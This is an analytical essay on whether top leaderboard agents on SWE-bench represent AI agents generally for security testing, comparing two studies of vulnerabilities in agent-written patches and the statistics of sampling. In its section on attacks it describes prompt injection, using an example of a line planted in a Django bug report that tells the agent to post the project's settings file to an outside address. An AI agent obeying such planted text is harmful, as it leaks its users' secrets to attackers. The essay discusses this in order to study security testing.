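# Whether Top-Ranked AI Agents Are a Representative Sample for Security Testing

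## Agents, leaderboards and security tests

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it plan, call tools and act over several steps. Agents fix bugs, look things up on the web and work through people's email. Attackers can exploit each of these jobs, so security researchers test agents, but they can test only a few at a time. They often pick those few from the top of a leaderboard, a public ranking of agents by benchmark score, and then write about AI agents in general. The ranking usually measures how many tasks an agent solves, not how secure it is.

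### The parts of an agent

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, defines an agent as a system with a language model at its core that plans, uses tools, acts in an outside environment and adjusts to the results. The language model is called the backbone model, and on its own it only turns text into more text. The harness is the software around it, which consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory carried between steps, and the control loop that continues or ends the run. Many papers call the harness a "scaffold" or "framework". An agent also has settings, such as a cap on the number of steps, which a tester can change without rewriting anything. Its default settings are the values that apply when the tester changes nothing, though the phrase has more than one meaning in practice.

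OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a bug report from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The bug is that Django's function for checking a username and password queries the database even when it receives no username.

An agent might handle it like this. The harness sends the backbone model the text of the report and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a command to search the project for the function's name. The harness runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and returns a file path. The model requests the file, proposes an edit, and then requests a run of the project's existing tests. If a test fails because of a mistake in the edit, the harness sends the error message to the model, which corrects the line. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or the run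 reaches its step limit. The harness then saves the difference between the old and new code as a patch. Django's own developers fixed the problem with two lines that make the function return immediately if the username or password is missing.

A test result applies to the combination of backbone model, harness and settings that was tested. A different model in the same harness might edit the wrong file, and a different harness might not give the model a search tool.

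### How SWE-bench scores and ranks

The Django report is one task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. They selected changes that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. Of these, they kept only those where at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. This left 2,294 issues, which make up the full test set.

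A script scores the agent's patch by applying it to the old code and running two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. For the Django report, such a test could call the login function without a username and fail if a database query went out. Tests in the second group already pass on the old code, and they check that the patch has not broken anything else. The median task has 51 of these. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, with no partial credit. The agent's score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

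Some of the original tasks were unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and released 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Each of these 500 tasks is worth 0.2 percentage points of the score. A 300-task Lite set is cheaper to run, but Verified became the set developers competed on.

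Developers who submit to the SWE-bench leaderboard run their own agents, evaluate the patches and send in the results. The leaderboard marks runs that the SWE-bench team performed or checked. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) counted 133 entries for SWE-bench Verified as of September 2025, of which companies had submitted 74. The entries came from only 59 distinct approaches, so one harness can hold several places with different backbone models. Eighteen entries did not name their backbone model. Martinez and Franch also warn that a developer may try several models and submit only the best result, in which case the leaderboard does not show how much the results varied.

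The top ten also depends on which leaderboard view a researcher uses. The full Verified leaderboard ranks submitted systems, which SWE-bench describes as a mix of simple agent loops and systems that make several attempts and review them. Another view ranks models that are all run in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, so that they can be compared directly.

Neither ranking measures security. A patch that resolves its issue but adds a vulnerability to the login code earns the same credit as a clean one, unless the project's tests catch the vulnerability. Passing the tests is a fairly weak guarantee even of ordinary quality. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the research organisation METR, describes a review in which project maintainers would not have merged many of the patches that had passed the automated grader. Martinez and Franch cite a check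 of three systems on Verified in which, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong.

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026. Its staff had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. They also found that every leading model they examined could reproduce the published fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. For the Django report, GPT-5.2 produced the right file, function and new condition from a short hint. A high score can thus partly reflect what a model saw in training. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but its *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are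 broken too.

### Three kinds of security test

"Agent security" covers at least three questions: whether an outsider can turn the agent against its user, whether the code the agent writes has vulnerabilities, and how well the agent finds and fixes vulnerabilities in other people's code.

**Attacks on the agent.** Most of the defensive work that Shahriar and colleagues surveyed concerns injection attacks. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in the agent's input, often in a web page, email or file, to make the agent follow them. For example, someone could have added a line to the Django report telling the reader to post the project's settings file to an outside address. The harness would have sent that line to the backbone model with the rest of the report, and the model might have complied. A tester plants many such lines, runs the agent on each and records what it does.

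The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the tester judges successful. Its meaning depends on how the tester counts attempts and on what counts as a success, such as whether the agent only has to try to send a file or the file has to arrive. If the tester tries each attack once, the result is a one-shot rate. If the tester makes k attempts at each goal and counts the goal as reached when at least one works, the result is an any-of-k rate. If every attack works one time in ten, independently of earlier tries, the one-shot rate will be near 10% and the any-of-10 rate near 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), even though the agent is equally secure in both cases. Shahriar and colleagues found that the field lacks universally comparable measures beyond attack success rate. Even attack success rates can be compared only between studies that count successes and attempts in the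 same way.

Even without an attacker, an agent can write insecure code. It can follow its user's instructions faithfully and still write a login function that lets anyone in. Chen and Jiang (2024), in *Evaluating Software Development Agents*, looked for such flaws in patches from SWE-bench Verified that had resolved their issues. They scanned the affected files before and after each patch with SonarQube, a tool that searches source code for known patterns of bugs and vulnerabilities without running it. Comparing the two scans shows whether the patch introduced or removed any vulnerabilities that SonarQube recognises.

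**Skill at security work.** *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) has 250 tasks in which agents must find and repair vulnerabilities that the researchers inserted into real open-source projects. The agent receives the project and a description of its threat model (who might attack it and how), but is not told what the weakness is, where it is or how many places need repair. A repair passes only if it blocks the researchers' exploits and leaves the project's normal functions working. The best of the eleven agents tested, Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code harness, solved an average of 67% of the tasks per attempt.

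In this test too, results depend on how successes are counted, and the scoring rule alone can change the order of two agents. The same agent solved 79% of tasks at least once when given four attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 6.6 points on the average attempt but fell slightly behind it, 72.8% to 73.6%, when one success in four attempts was enough.

An agent that is very good at fixing vulnerabilities in other people's code could still follow a malicious instruction in a bug report. Findings about one kind of security therefore do not automatically apply to another.

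### Why researchers choose agents from the top

The most practical reason is that the outputs are already public. Chen and Jiang collected 4,892 patches by ten agents from the files behind the Verified leaderboard, so they didn't need to run the agents themselves. METR likewise reused runs from Epoch AI.

Running agents afresh costs money. Jimenez and colleagues note that evaluation on SWE-bench can be slow and expensive, which is partly why they made the Lite set. On CWE-bench, eleven agents made four attempts at each of 250 tasks, and the average costs that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues list for each agent add up to roughly $19,600 in model fees. That total covers one reasoning-effort setting and one harness per model. Every further setting or harness would add to it, so a researcher with a small budget has good reason to download existing runs.

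Reputation is another reason researchers choose top-ranked agents. Readers and reviewers recognise names such as Amazon Q Developer, and a high rank seems to answer the objection that the researcher tested something weak or out of date. Chen and Jiang justify choosing the top ten by saying that they represent the state of the art. METR gives a similar reason for concentrating on Anthropic's models, which had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history.

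A researcher can also make the claim without citing a ranking. In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test of security skill from 200 real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. Agents had to either write a proof of concept (an input that triggers the vulnerability) or patch the code. The researchers call their three chosen harnesses "state-of-the-art" and justify each by its features: SWE-agent has a specialised interface for software work, OpenHands is versatile, and Aider is good at editing code and understanding a whole project. They combined these with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which they describe as "strong representative models" covering both general-purpose and reasoning models. They cite no leaderboard position for any of these choices. Because of budget limits, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran on all 200 vulnerabilities, and the wider comparison used 80.

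This is a sensible way to pick agents for a new benchmark, and Lee and colleagues are more open about their reasons than they had to be. But an agent can be "state of the art", or near the front of the field, without being "representative" of a larger group, and Lee and colleagues do not specify which group they mean or in what respect the agents resemble it. This matters when interpreting the results. The best agents succeeded on 18% of the proof-of-concept tasks and 34% of the patching tasks, and Lee and colleagues attribute the low proof-of-concept scores to abilities that "current LLMs lack". That explanation is about language models in general, although the study tested only three models in three harnesses.

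The wider statement may have been true in 2025. If the strongest agents cannot do a task, it is reasonable to guess that weaker ones cannot either, provided that the agents were ranked on the skill the task requires. This guess is much harder to make about prompt injection or flaws in generated code, where the number of tasks an agent solves may be a poor predictor of how it behaves. It is therefore unclear how far results from top-ranked agents apply to untested ones.

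## Two security studies of top agents on SWE-bench

Two studies of SWE-bench patches reached different conclusions about whether high-ranking agents write vulnerable code. Chen and Jiang scanned patches from ten top-ranked agents and found no vulnerabilities. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, confirmed 53 vulnerabilities in patches from four high-performing agents. OpenHands wrote 44 of them and was not among Chen and Jiang's ten agents.

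The results may differ because the earlier study missed the dangerous agent, but the two teams also used different issues, kept different patches and ran different scanners. Vulnerabilities were so rare in both samples that the results may not conflict.

### How the two studies were designed

Chen and Jiang selected the top ten entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard on 25 August 2024. Gru ranked first, resolving 45.2% of the 500 issues, and SWE-agent with GPT-4o ranked tenth, resolving 23.2%. The ten entries came from eight products, because Amazon Q Developer appeared in two versions and SWE-agent with two backbone models.

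Chen and Jiang ran their before-and-after SonarQube scans only on patches that had resolved their issue, because a project is most likely to merge those. The ten agents produced 1,663 such patches for 330 issues. (Slightly fewer may have been scanned, since the totals in the accompanying bug analysis add up to 1,642.) They also scanned the fixes that the projects' developers had written for all 500 issues.

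Sajadi and colleagues used the full test set of 2,294 issues and chose agents with high resolve rates and public patches. The first version of their paper covered OpenHands, AutoCodeRover and HoneyComb, which had resolved 29.4%, 24.9% and 22.1% of the issues. The current version adds SWE-agent. They scanned both successful and failed patches, so most of the patches from the first three agents were failed attempts.

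The researchers ran three scanners on the files before and after each patch: Bandit and Semgrep, which look mainly for insecure patterns in the code, and CodeQL, which can trace how data moves through a program. They counted a new vulnerability as a candidate only if at least two scanners reported it in the same file. They then read every candidate, assuming that an attacker could control the function's input, and kept the finding only if the code did not adequately check or clean that input. They discarded warnings in test files and throwaway scripts.

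| | Chen and Jiang | Sajadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Top ten entries on Verified, August 2024 | OpenHands, AutoCodeRover, HoneyComb, SWE-agent |
| Issues | 500 (Verified) | 2,294 (full test set) |
| Patches scanned | Only those that resolved the issue, about 1,663 | All, resolved or not |
| Scanners | SonarQube, free edition | Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL |
| Further checks | None reported for vulnerabilities | Two-of-three vote, then manual review |
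| Vulnerabilities in agents' patches | 0 | 53 |

AutoCodeRover, HoneyComb and SWE-agent appear in both studies, but the versions may differ. AutoCodeRover, for example, used GPT-4o in the earlier study and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the later one. The OpenHands entry used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated October 2024, so no leaderboard snapshot from August could have included it. Its absence from the top ten is due to the date of the sample and is not evidence that Chen and Jiang chose badly.

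### Forty-four findings from one agent

The second study's results look very different depending on the column. The percentages in the last column are the number of affected issues divided by 2,294.

| Source of patches | Candidates after the vote | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Affected issues | Share of issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 195 | 44 | 11 | 0.48% |
| SWE-agent | 54 | 4 | 4 | 0.17% |
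| AutoCodeRover | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.13% |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.09% |
| Project developers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.09% |

OpenHands had 11 to 22 times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as the other agents, but about three to five times as many affected issues. The ratios differ mostly because three issues, two in Django and one in the testing tool pytest, account for 35 of its 44 findings. OpenHands produced a patch more than 500,000 lines long for one of the Django issues. Its patches changed 11 files on average, but the 11 patches with confirmed vulnerabilities changed an average of 344.

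The number of affected issues is a better measure for comparing agents than the number of vulnerabilities. OpenHands's 35 vulnerabilities were in three patches and probably came from three runs that went wrong, so counting them as 35 separate pieces of evidence exaggerates how much we know about the agent. The number of vulnerabilities still matters to someone who has to fix one of those patches.

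Manual review also narrowed the gap between SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover. SWE-agent had 18 times as many findings after the vote alone, but four to AutoCodeRover's three after review. Many of the discarded OpenHands candidates were in files unrelated to the repair: 75 in packages or tool files that the agent had left in the project, 35 in scripts for reproducing the bug and 12 in test files. SWE-agent also leaves files behind. In Chen and Jiang's data, its patches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased the number of files from 574 to 1,214. Counting every warning in every new file would therefore partly measure how many unneeded files each agent leaves behind.

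Some of the confirmed findings are still serious coding mistakes. In one Django issue, the framework generated invalid database queries when a validation rule included a sort order. Django's developers fixed this by removing the sort order before building the query. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's usual query system and wrote the database query directly in SQL. Its code passed values to the database safely but inserted field names directly into the query text. Anyone who controlled a field name could therefore insert database commands, a vulnerability known as SQL injection. Bandit and Semgrep both detected it.

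The other agents have too few findings to support much of a pattern. All three of AutoCodeRover's findings are on issues that human annotators had flagged for vague descriptions, faulty tests or similar problems. This is weak evidence that bad issues lead to bad code, because the annotators had flagged 1,160 of the 2,294 issues, just over half, so three out of three would happen by chance about 13% of the time. Only ten of OpenHands' 44 findings are on flagged issues.

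The flags do affect how the two studies compare. OpenAI built Verified to leave such issues out, so Chen and Jiang would not have encountered AutoCodeRover's three cases even if they had tested the same version of the agent.

### Whether the results conflict

The three agents other than OpenHands had 9 affected cases among 6,882 agent-issue pairs (3 × 2,294), a rate of 0.13%. At that rate, we would expect about two vulnerable patches among the 1,663 resolved patches from Chen and Jiang's ten agents. The chance of finding none would be (1 − 0.0013)¹⁶⁶³, or about 11%.

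An 11% event is not especially surprising. With zero findings in 1,663 patches, the usual 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.18%, the rate at which a sample this size would still have no findings 5% of the time. The three agents' rate is below that, so the earlier result does not show that the top ten were safer than AutoCodeRover, HoneyComb and SWE-agent were in the later study.

OpenHands' rate of 0.48% is above the bound. If all ten agents had behaved like OpenHands, we would expect about eight affected patches, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a thousand. But a top-ten sample could easily include one such agent and still contain no affected patches. An agent with OpenHands' rate and 200 resolved patches would produce about one affected patch on average, and none 38% of the time.

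These calculations treat every patch as independent, which overstates the evidence. The 1,663 patches address only 330 issues, and agents working on the same issue often edit the same file. If an issue involves no user input or sensitive operation, no agent has much opportunity to introduce a vulnerability. In the extreme case where all patches for an issue are equally safe or unsafe, Chen and Jiang have 330 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to about 0.9%, which is also consistent with the OpenHands result. The correct bound is somewhere between the original one and 0.9%, but the published totals are not enough to determine where.

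The calculation also applies a rate from patches of all kinds to patches that passed their tests. I expect failed attempts to include more of the sprawling rewrites that caused trouble for OpenHands, although the published counts don't show whether they do. Restricting the scan to resolved patches makes sense if a project merges only patches that pass its tests. It is less suitable for judging what an agent writes, since a user with a new bug doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests to filter the patches.

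The filter also doesn't guarantee that the remaining patches are good. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents.

### What the scanners could detect

There is good reason to doubt my assumption so far that SonarQube would have detected a vulnerability if an agent had written one.

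Chen and Jiang found no vulnerabilities in the original files, the files patched by agents or the files patched by developers. Their scanner, SonarQube, was working, because it reported 97 bugs in the original versions of the files that developers patched. But these results don't show whether it could detect vulnerabilities in these files. The code may have had none, or SonarQube may have lacked the rules to find them.

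They used SonarQube's free edition and wrote that it has the same detection rules as the commercial one. But Sonar's *Feature comparison table* lists the detection of injection vulnerabilities as "Not available" in the free edition. These flaws let an attacker's text reach a database query, a system command or another place where the program will act on it. The commercial editions find them by tracing untrusted input through the code to those places.

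The table describes the current product, and the study dates from 2024, but the gap is older than the study. In a thread on the company's forum, *Is there any way to enable SQL injection screening for python?*, a user of version 8.9, which predates Chen and Jiang's study by several years, asked why the scanner missed a possible SQL injection and was told that the Python rule comes only with the commercial editions. Unless Sonar made the rules free for a short time in between, Chen and Jiang's scanner could not report the kind of SQL injection that OpenHands wrote into Django.

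This is a large gap, because injection flaws are common among the vulnerabilities that Sajadi and colleagues confirmed. In OpenHands' patches, the most common types were command injection (10 findings), which lets an attacker run a command on the system, and eval injection (8), which makes the program run an attacker's text as code. The confirmed findings for the other three agents also include both types.

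SonarQube also separates "vulnerabilities" from "security hotspots", which are places where a developer should check whether extra protection is needed. Sonar's *Security-related rules* explains that most injection rules are vulnerability rules. Chen and Jiang report only vulnerabilities, the category most affected by the missing rules. Their count would leave out any warnings that the free edition classed as hotspots.

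The later study's tools were more sensitive, but they also missed some flaws. Requiring two scanners to agree removes many false alarms but discards real flaws that only one scanner can recognise. Sajadi and colleagues checked 60 of the discarded warnings, 20 from each scanner, and found that six pointed to insecure code that a patch had added. Four of the six were in developers' patches and two were in AI-generated ones. As the researchers acknowledge, the sample is too small to estimate how many vulnerabilities were missed overall, but it shows that their count of 53 is too low.

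The vote may also have been biased against OpenHands. Scanners have more opportunities to report something in large or heavily edited files, so two of them are more likely to agree. Manual review can remove false alarms from those files, but it cannot recover real flaws that the vote missed in small files.

*Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines agent patches into which attackers successfully introduced vulnerabilities. Rule-based scanners were ineffective at detecting these vulnerabilities, and their performance depended heavily on their rules. A clean scan is therefore little evidence about the kinds of vulnerability a scanner doesn't cover, and more scanning would not solve this problem without the right rules.

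### Which differences come from the agents

The comparison within the second study is the most informative. OpenHands, AutoCodeRover, HoneyComb and SWE-agent faced the same 2,294 issues, and their patches went through the same scanners and review criteria. If the four agents had been equally likely to produce an affected patch, OpenHands would have had 11 or more of the 20 affected cases about 0.4% of the time. Any of the four could have been the outlier, so a fairer figure is the chance that at least one of them would have had that many, which is about 1.6%. This is decent evidence that something about OpenHands as submitted made a difference, even allowing for the bias towards large patches.

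The cause is harder to identify. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover used the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the backbone model alone cannot explain the gap between them. The harness is an obvious possible cause, because OpenHands lets the model run commands, write new scripts and edit any part of the project. The first version of Sajadi and colleagues' paper linked the higher number of vulnerabilities to this greater autonomy. The current version withdraws that conclusion and notes that the study does not isolate autonomy as a cause. The withdrawal was right, because the harnesses differ in many ways at once. The settings that developers chose for a leaderboard submission may also differ from the ones their users get.

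We can learn much less about agents by comparing the two studies with each other. Chen and Jiang found no vulnerabilities and the later study found 53, but the studies used different agents, issues, patch filters and scanners. Any of these could explain the difference, and for the three agents other than OpenHands there may be no difference. I think the scanner is the most likely reason Chen and Jiang found none, because SonarQube lacked the rules for a major class of vulnerability. But we can't infer from this how many a better scanner would have found.

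Researchers could separate some of these explanations without rerunning any agent, since both sets of patches are public. Running the three scanners and the manual review on Chen and Jiang's patches would show how much of their zero count was due to SonarQube. Repeating the later analysis on resolved patches only, and then only on the issues in Verified, would show how much the filter and the choice of issues mattered. Neither test would identify which part of OpenHands caused its results, because that requires changing one part of the agent at a time.

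The choice of tasks also limits both studies, because many SWE-bench issues offer few chances to write a vulnerability. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* instead uses 186 feature requests for which human programmers had previously committed vulnerable code. On these, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions 57% of the time but secure ones only 11.8% of the time. The contrast with SWE-agent's four affected issues out of 2,294 is large, although the results are not directly comparable because the backbone model and the definition of security may both differ. Researchers will learn little about how agents handle dangerous tasks from a sample in which such tasks are rare, however carefully they choose the agents.

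Chen and Jiang limited their security finding to the issues they had studied and recommended testing agents on tasks more prone to vulnerabilities. They also warned that 500 Python issues might not represent other languages or kinds of project. They were confident about the agents because the leaderboard data were current when they collected them, which supports a claim about the leading agents of August 2024.

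Sajadi and colleagues are even more cautious. They call their models and agents a relevant but not exhaustive sample and avoid strong statistical claims about the agents. They warn that the OpenHands result can be generalised only so far because the findings are concentrated in a few issues, and that the low counts for the other three agents don't prove those agents are secure.

The agents in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and the top score on Verified has since risen from Gru's 45.2% to the 78.8% that Yu and colleagues reported in 2026. Newer agents may write fewer vulnerabilities because they understand the code better, or more because they attempt larger changes. We can't determine which from the older agents' rates of 0.13% and 0.48%.

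## What a sample of agents can represent

Chen and Jiang chose their ten entries as the state of the art and also called them a "diverse group". These are different reasons for trusting a sample, since high-scoring agents show how the leading agents behave and a varied set shows how much agents differ from one another. Whether either kind of sample can support a statement about "AI agents" depends on which agents are meant and what is being claimed about them.

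### Population, frame, sample and estimand

The target population is the set of agents and settings that a researcher wants to draw conclusions about. The sampling frame is the list the researcher draws agents from, and the sample is the agents tested. The estimand is the quantity in the target population that the researcher is estimating, such as the share of all patches written by coding agents this year that contain a vulnerability.

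Chen and Jiang used the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard on 25 August 2024 as their sampling frame and its top ten entries as their sample. Their estimate was zero vulnerabilities in about 1,663 patches. The target population is less clear, because "the state of the art" could mean those ten entries or every advanced agent of the time.

*Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (Baltes and Ralph, 2020) defines representativeness as how closely a sample's properties of interest resemble those of the target population. A sample can therefore be representative in one respect and badly skewed in another. For example, ten agents might write patches of typical length but be far more skilled than most agents.

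A larger sample doesn't help if the list it is drawn from leaves out part of the population. Baltes and Ralph give the example of a researcher who wants to study all software projects in Brazil but has only a list of public-sector ones. Sampling more projects from that list would tell the researcher more about the public sector but nothing about private companies. Similarly, a researcher who tested every agent on the leaderboard would learn nothing about a product whose developer never submitted it.

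Security researchers who pick agents by hand follow normal practice in software engineering research. Baltes and Ralph reviewed 120 papers from four leading journals and conferences and found that only 17 of 204 sampling steps used random selection. Eleven of those 17 drew from a set that someone had already chosen by other means. Random selection is rare partly because nobody has a complete list of the world's software projects or developers to draw from, and the same is true of AI agents. Baltes and Ralph don't object to deliberate selection, but they do object when researchers admit a biased sample under "limitations" and then write conclusions as if their findings were universal.

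### Four populations behind the phrase "AI agents"

The narrowest population a sample could represent is the agents on the leaderboard. A top-ten list leaves out the lower-ranked agents, which can score much lower. When Martinez and Franch counted the SWE-bench Verified entries in September 2025, the best had resolved 76.8% of the issues and the median entry 46.6%.

A second population is all the agents that someone could buy or download. A leaderboard includes only systems that somebody chose to submit. Martinez and Franch found 88 distinct approaches across the SWE-bench Lite and Verified leaderboards, and 29 of them were only on Lite. Verified therefore missed a third of the approaches even among developers who had submitted to SWE-bench. Leaderboards also include systems outside this population, because some entries are research code with no product behind them, and others are available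 only on request or under a business agreement.

The sampling frame can also change when a leaderboard changes its entry rules. Since 18 November 2025, SWE-bench Verified has accepted new entries only from academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications, according to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, a summary of the repository that holds the submissions. Seven of the ten entries Chen and Jiang sampled came from companies, so a researcher who repeated their procedure on new entries would sample a different kind of agent.

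How much insecure code agents are adding to the world's software depends on which agents are in use and how much work each does. A top-ten list gives every entry the same weight. The four agents studied by Sajadi and colleagues had confirmed vulnerabilities on 0.22% of issues when weighted equally. That rate would be 0.37% if OpenHands did 70% of the work and the other three did 10% each, but 0.17% if OpenHands did 10% and the others did 30% each. These work shares are invented, and a leaderboard doesn't contain the usage figures needed to replace them.

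The last population is the agents people will be using when they read the study. Amazon Q Developer appears twice in Chen and Jiang's top ten. Its May version resolved 25.6% of the issues, and its July version resolved 38.8%. Gru led the list with 45.2%, but that score would have been below the median entry about a year later.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers kept using intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although these were obsolete within two years. It proposes that security benchmarks work like a consumer price index, with a representative basket of tasks that changes as the real mix changes. The agents tested could be chosen the same way. But even an up-to-date basket contains no future agents, so a forecast also needs a reason to think the behaviour seen in the tested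 agents will persist.

### What different conclusions need

These gaps matter more for some conclusions than for others. The sentence "AI coding agents write vulnerable code" can mean at least four things, which require different evidence.

The claim that AI agents write vulnerable code may only mean that some agent has done so. One verified case is enough to show this, such as the SQL injection vulnerability that OpenHands wrote into Django. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, often serves as an "existence proof". If the vulnerability is real, it doesn't matter how the tester chose the agent. Chen and Jiang's clean result can't refute the claim, since a vulnerability could exist in any patch they didn't scan.

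The sentence "agents write vulnerable code" may be a claim about how common the problem is, which requires a representative sample and a stated unit, such as agents or issues. In the study by Sajadi and colleagues, all four agents wrote at least one vulnerability, but they did so in fewer than 0.5% of the issues that any of them attempted. A reader who sees only the sentence can't tell which of these figures it is based on. Deliberately varying the agents makes a study less likely to overlook a large group, but Baltes and Ralph warn that percentages from such a sample are unreliable because the groups may not be in their true proportions.

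A third reading is that agents write *more* vulnerable code than people do. Testing this requires matched conditions. In the study by Sajadi and colleagues, the project developers had as few affected issues as HoneyComb, the best of the agents. But the projects had already accepted the developers' patches, whereas the agents' patches included failed attempts that nobody had reviewed. A fair test would put both sets of patches through the same review, or neither. Even then, the result would apply only to these four agents unless they represented a larger group.

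Finally, someone might mean that agents write vulnerable code because of how they work. This claim can apply far beyond the sample if untested agents share the mechanism. Baltes and Ralph call this general form of argument universality and give the example of Fitts's law, which uses a target's size and distance to predict how long a person takes to point at it. If the law holds for everyone, researchers can study it with any group of people.

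Prompt injection is a promising case for generalising from top-ranked agents to others. Any agent whose harness passes an outsider's bug report to the backbone model as text gives the outsider a chance to influence the model, whatever the agent's rank. Attack success rates can still differ, because models vary in how often they comply and harnesses vary in what they let the model do next. The case for generalising about vulnerable code is weaker. Before generalising from OpenHands' SQL injection, a researcher would have to show that other agents also tend to bypass a framework's query system.

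### "If even the best agents fail"

Researchers who test only top agents can still try to generalize to the rest by arguing that if even the best agents fail, the others must fail too. This argument from strength has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A high rank on the leaderboard reflects skill at the task.
2. Skill at the task makes an agent more secure.
3. So lower-ranked, untested agents are no safer than the top-ranked ones that failed.

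There is a good case that more skilled agents tend to write safer code. Many vulnerabilities are mistakes, and a better programmer makes fewer of them. A more skilled agent than OpenHands, for example, would have been more likely to find the simple, safe fix that Django's developers used. The best-scoring entry that Martinez and Franch counted came from a publicly traded company, which can presumably afford more security work than a student project can. The link between skill and security only has to be strong enough that the top-ranked agents are rarely the least secure.

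The usual objection to the first premise is that SWE-bench measures skill poorly because its grader passes many patches that maintainers would reject. In METR's small check for the opposite error, maintainers found valid patches that the grader had rejected on only one of 27 issues. The grader is therefore mostly too lenient, which alone wouldn't change the ranking if it raised every agent's score equally. Many ranks are also nearly tied. Second to fifth place in the 2024 list were only 3.6 points apart, and the usual margin of error for a score near 40% on 500 issues is about 4.3 points either way. The margin on the difference between two agents is somewhat smaller because they attempted the same issues, but the gap between second and fifth still doesn't mean much. The first premise is safer when it compares the top of the list with the bottom.

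The second premise is more doubtful. Since SWE-bench doesn't score security, developers can raise their agents' rankings without making them any more secure. Skill may even make an agent more vulnerable to prompt injection, because an agent that is good at following complicated instructions may also be good at following an attacker's.

Even if both premises are true on average, the conclusion doesn't follow for every agent, because a less capable agent may be safer by doing less. SWE-agent with GPT-4o, in tenth place, generated patches for 450 of the 500 issues, while Gru generated one for all 500, and the 50 patches that SWE-agent didn't generate couldn't introduce vulnerabilities. Similarly, an agent that can't work out how to attach a file can't send one to an attacker. Harnesses also vary in ways that have little to do with skill. For example, a harness that asks the user for permission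 before every command may be awkward to run on a benchmark but quite safe in an office.

The argument that lower-ranked agents will fail wherever the best one does can be wrong even for task skill, which the leaderboard measures. Gru, the top-ranked agent, failed to resolve 274 issues. According to Chen and Jiang's data, the other nine entries together resolved 104 of them, and AppMap Navie, in seventh place, resolved 18. A higher average score doesn't mean that one agent's failures are a subset of another's, and there is no reason to expect security failures to be nested that way either.

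The argument is most convincing for tests of security skill, such as finding vulnerabilities, because there the rank and the result can measure the same ability. Even then, it can only indicate whether weaker agents would do better or worse, not how often they would fail. If the best agents show no failures, the argument provides no reassurance about weaker ones, so it can't extend Chen and Jiang's finding of zero to the rest of the leaderboard.

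### Many issues but few agents

A study of ten agents on 500 issues has thousands of results, which can make its conclusions look more certain than they are. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a version of this problem, the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", using a thought experiment from Edmund Coleman's 1964 work.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells an example in which a researcher wants to know whether people do better at a task, such as typing, with nouns than with verbs. She picks some nouns and verbs, tests many people on them and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. A colleague picks other words and finds an equally significant advantage for verbs. Both results can be correct for the words tested even if nouns and verbs don't differ in general. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, because they would all see the same words.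 The researchers treated their words as a fixed effect, as though any other selection would give the same result, when the words were a random effect, a source of variation like the people.

Ball and colleagues showed that it is easy to make the same mistake with language models. They asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in a list of 20 items, each "mango" or "peach". It answered correctly in 48.2% of 500 trials. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, accuracy rose to 76.2%. When they kept the original wording but replaced the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra", it fell to 29.6%. The standard formula gives the first result a margin of error of about 4.4 points, but it assumes that the random lists are the only source of variation. Ball and colleagues conclude that such a margin is only a lower bound if wording and content also matter. GPT-4 is an old model,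 but the statistical point doesn't depend on its age.

Sajadi and colleagues tested four agents on 2,294 issues each, and 20 of the 9,176 attempts led to confirmed vulnerabilities. If the four agents are the whole population of interest, the average rate is 0.22%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.12% to 0.31%. If they stand for a larger population of agents, the sample size is four, and an interval based on how much their rates differ runs from zero to about 0.5%. Even this interval is optimistic, because it treats the four as a random draw from that population, and the researchers chose them for their high resolve rates and public patches.

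Adding another 2,000 issues would narrow the first interval but do little to narrow the second. Adding agents would narrow the second, but only to the extent that they differ from the ones already tested.

### Agents that share parts

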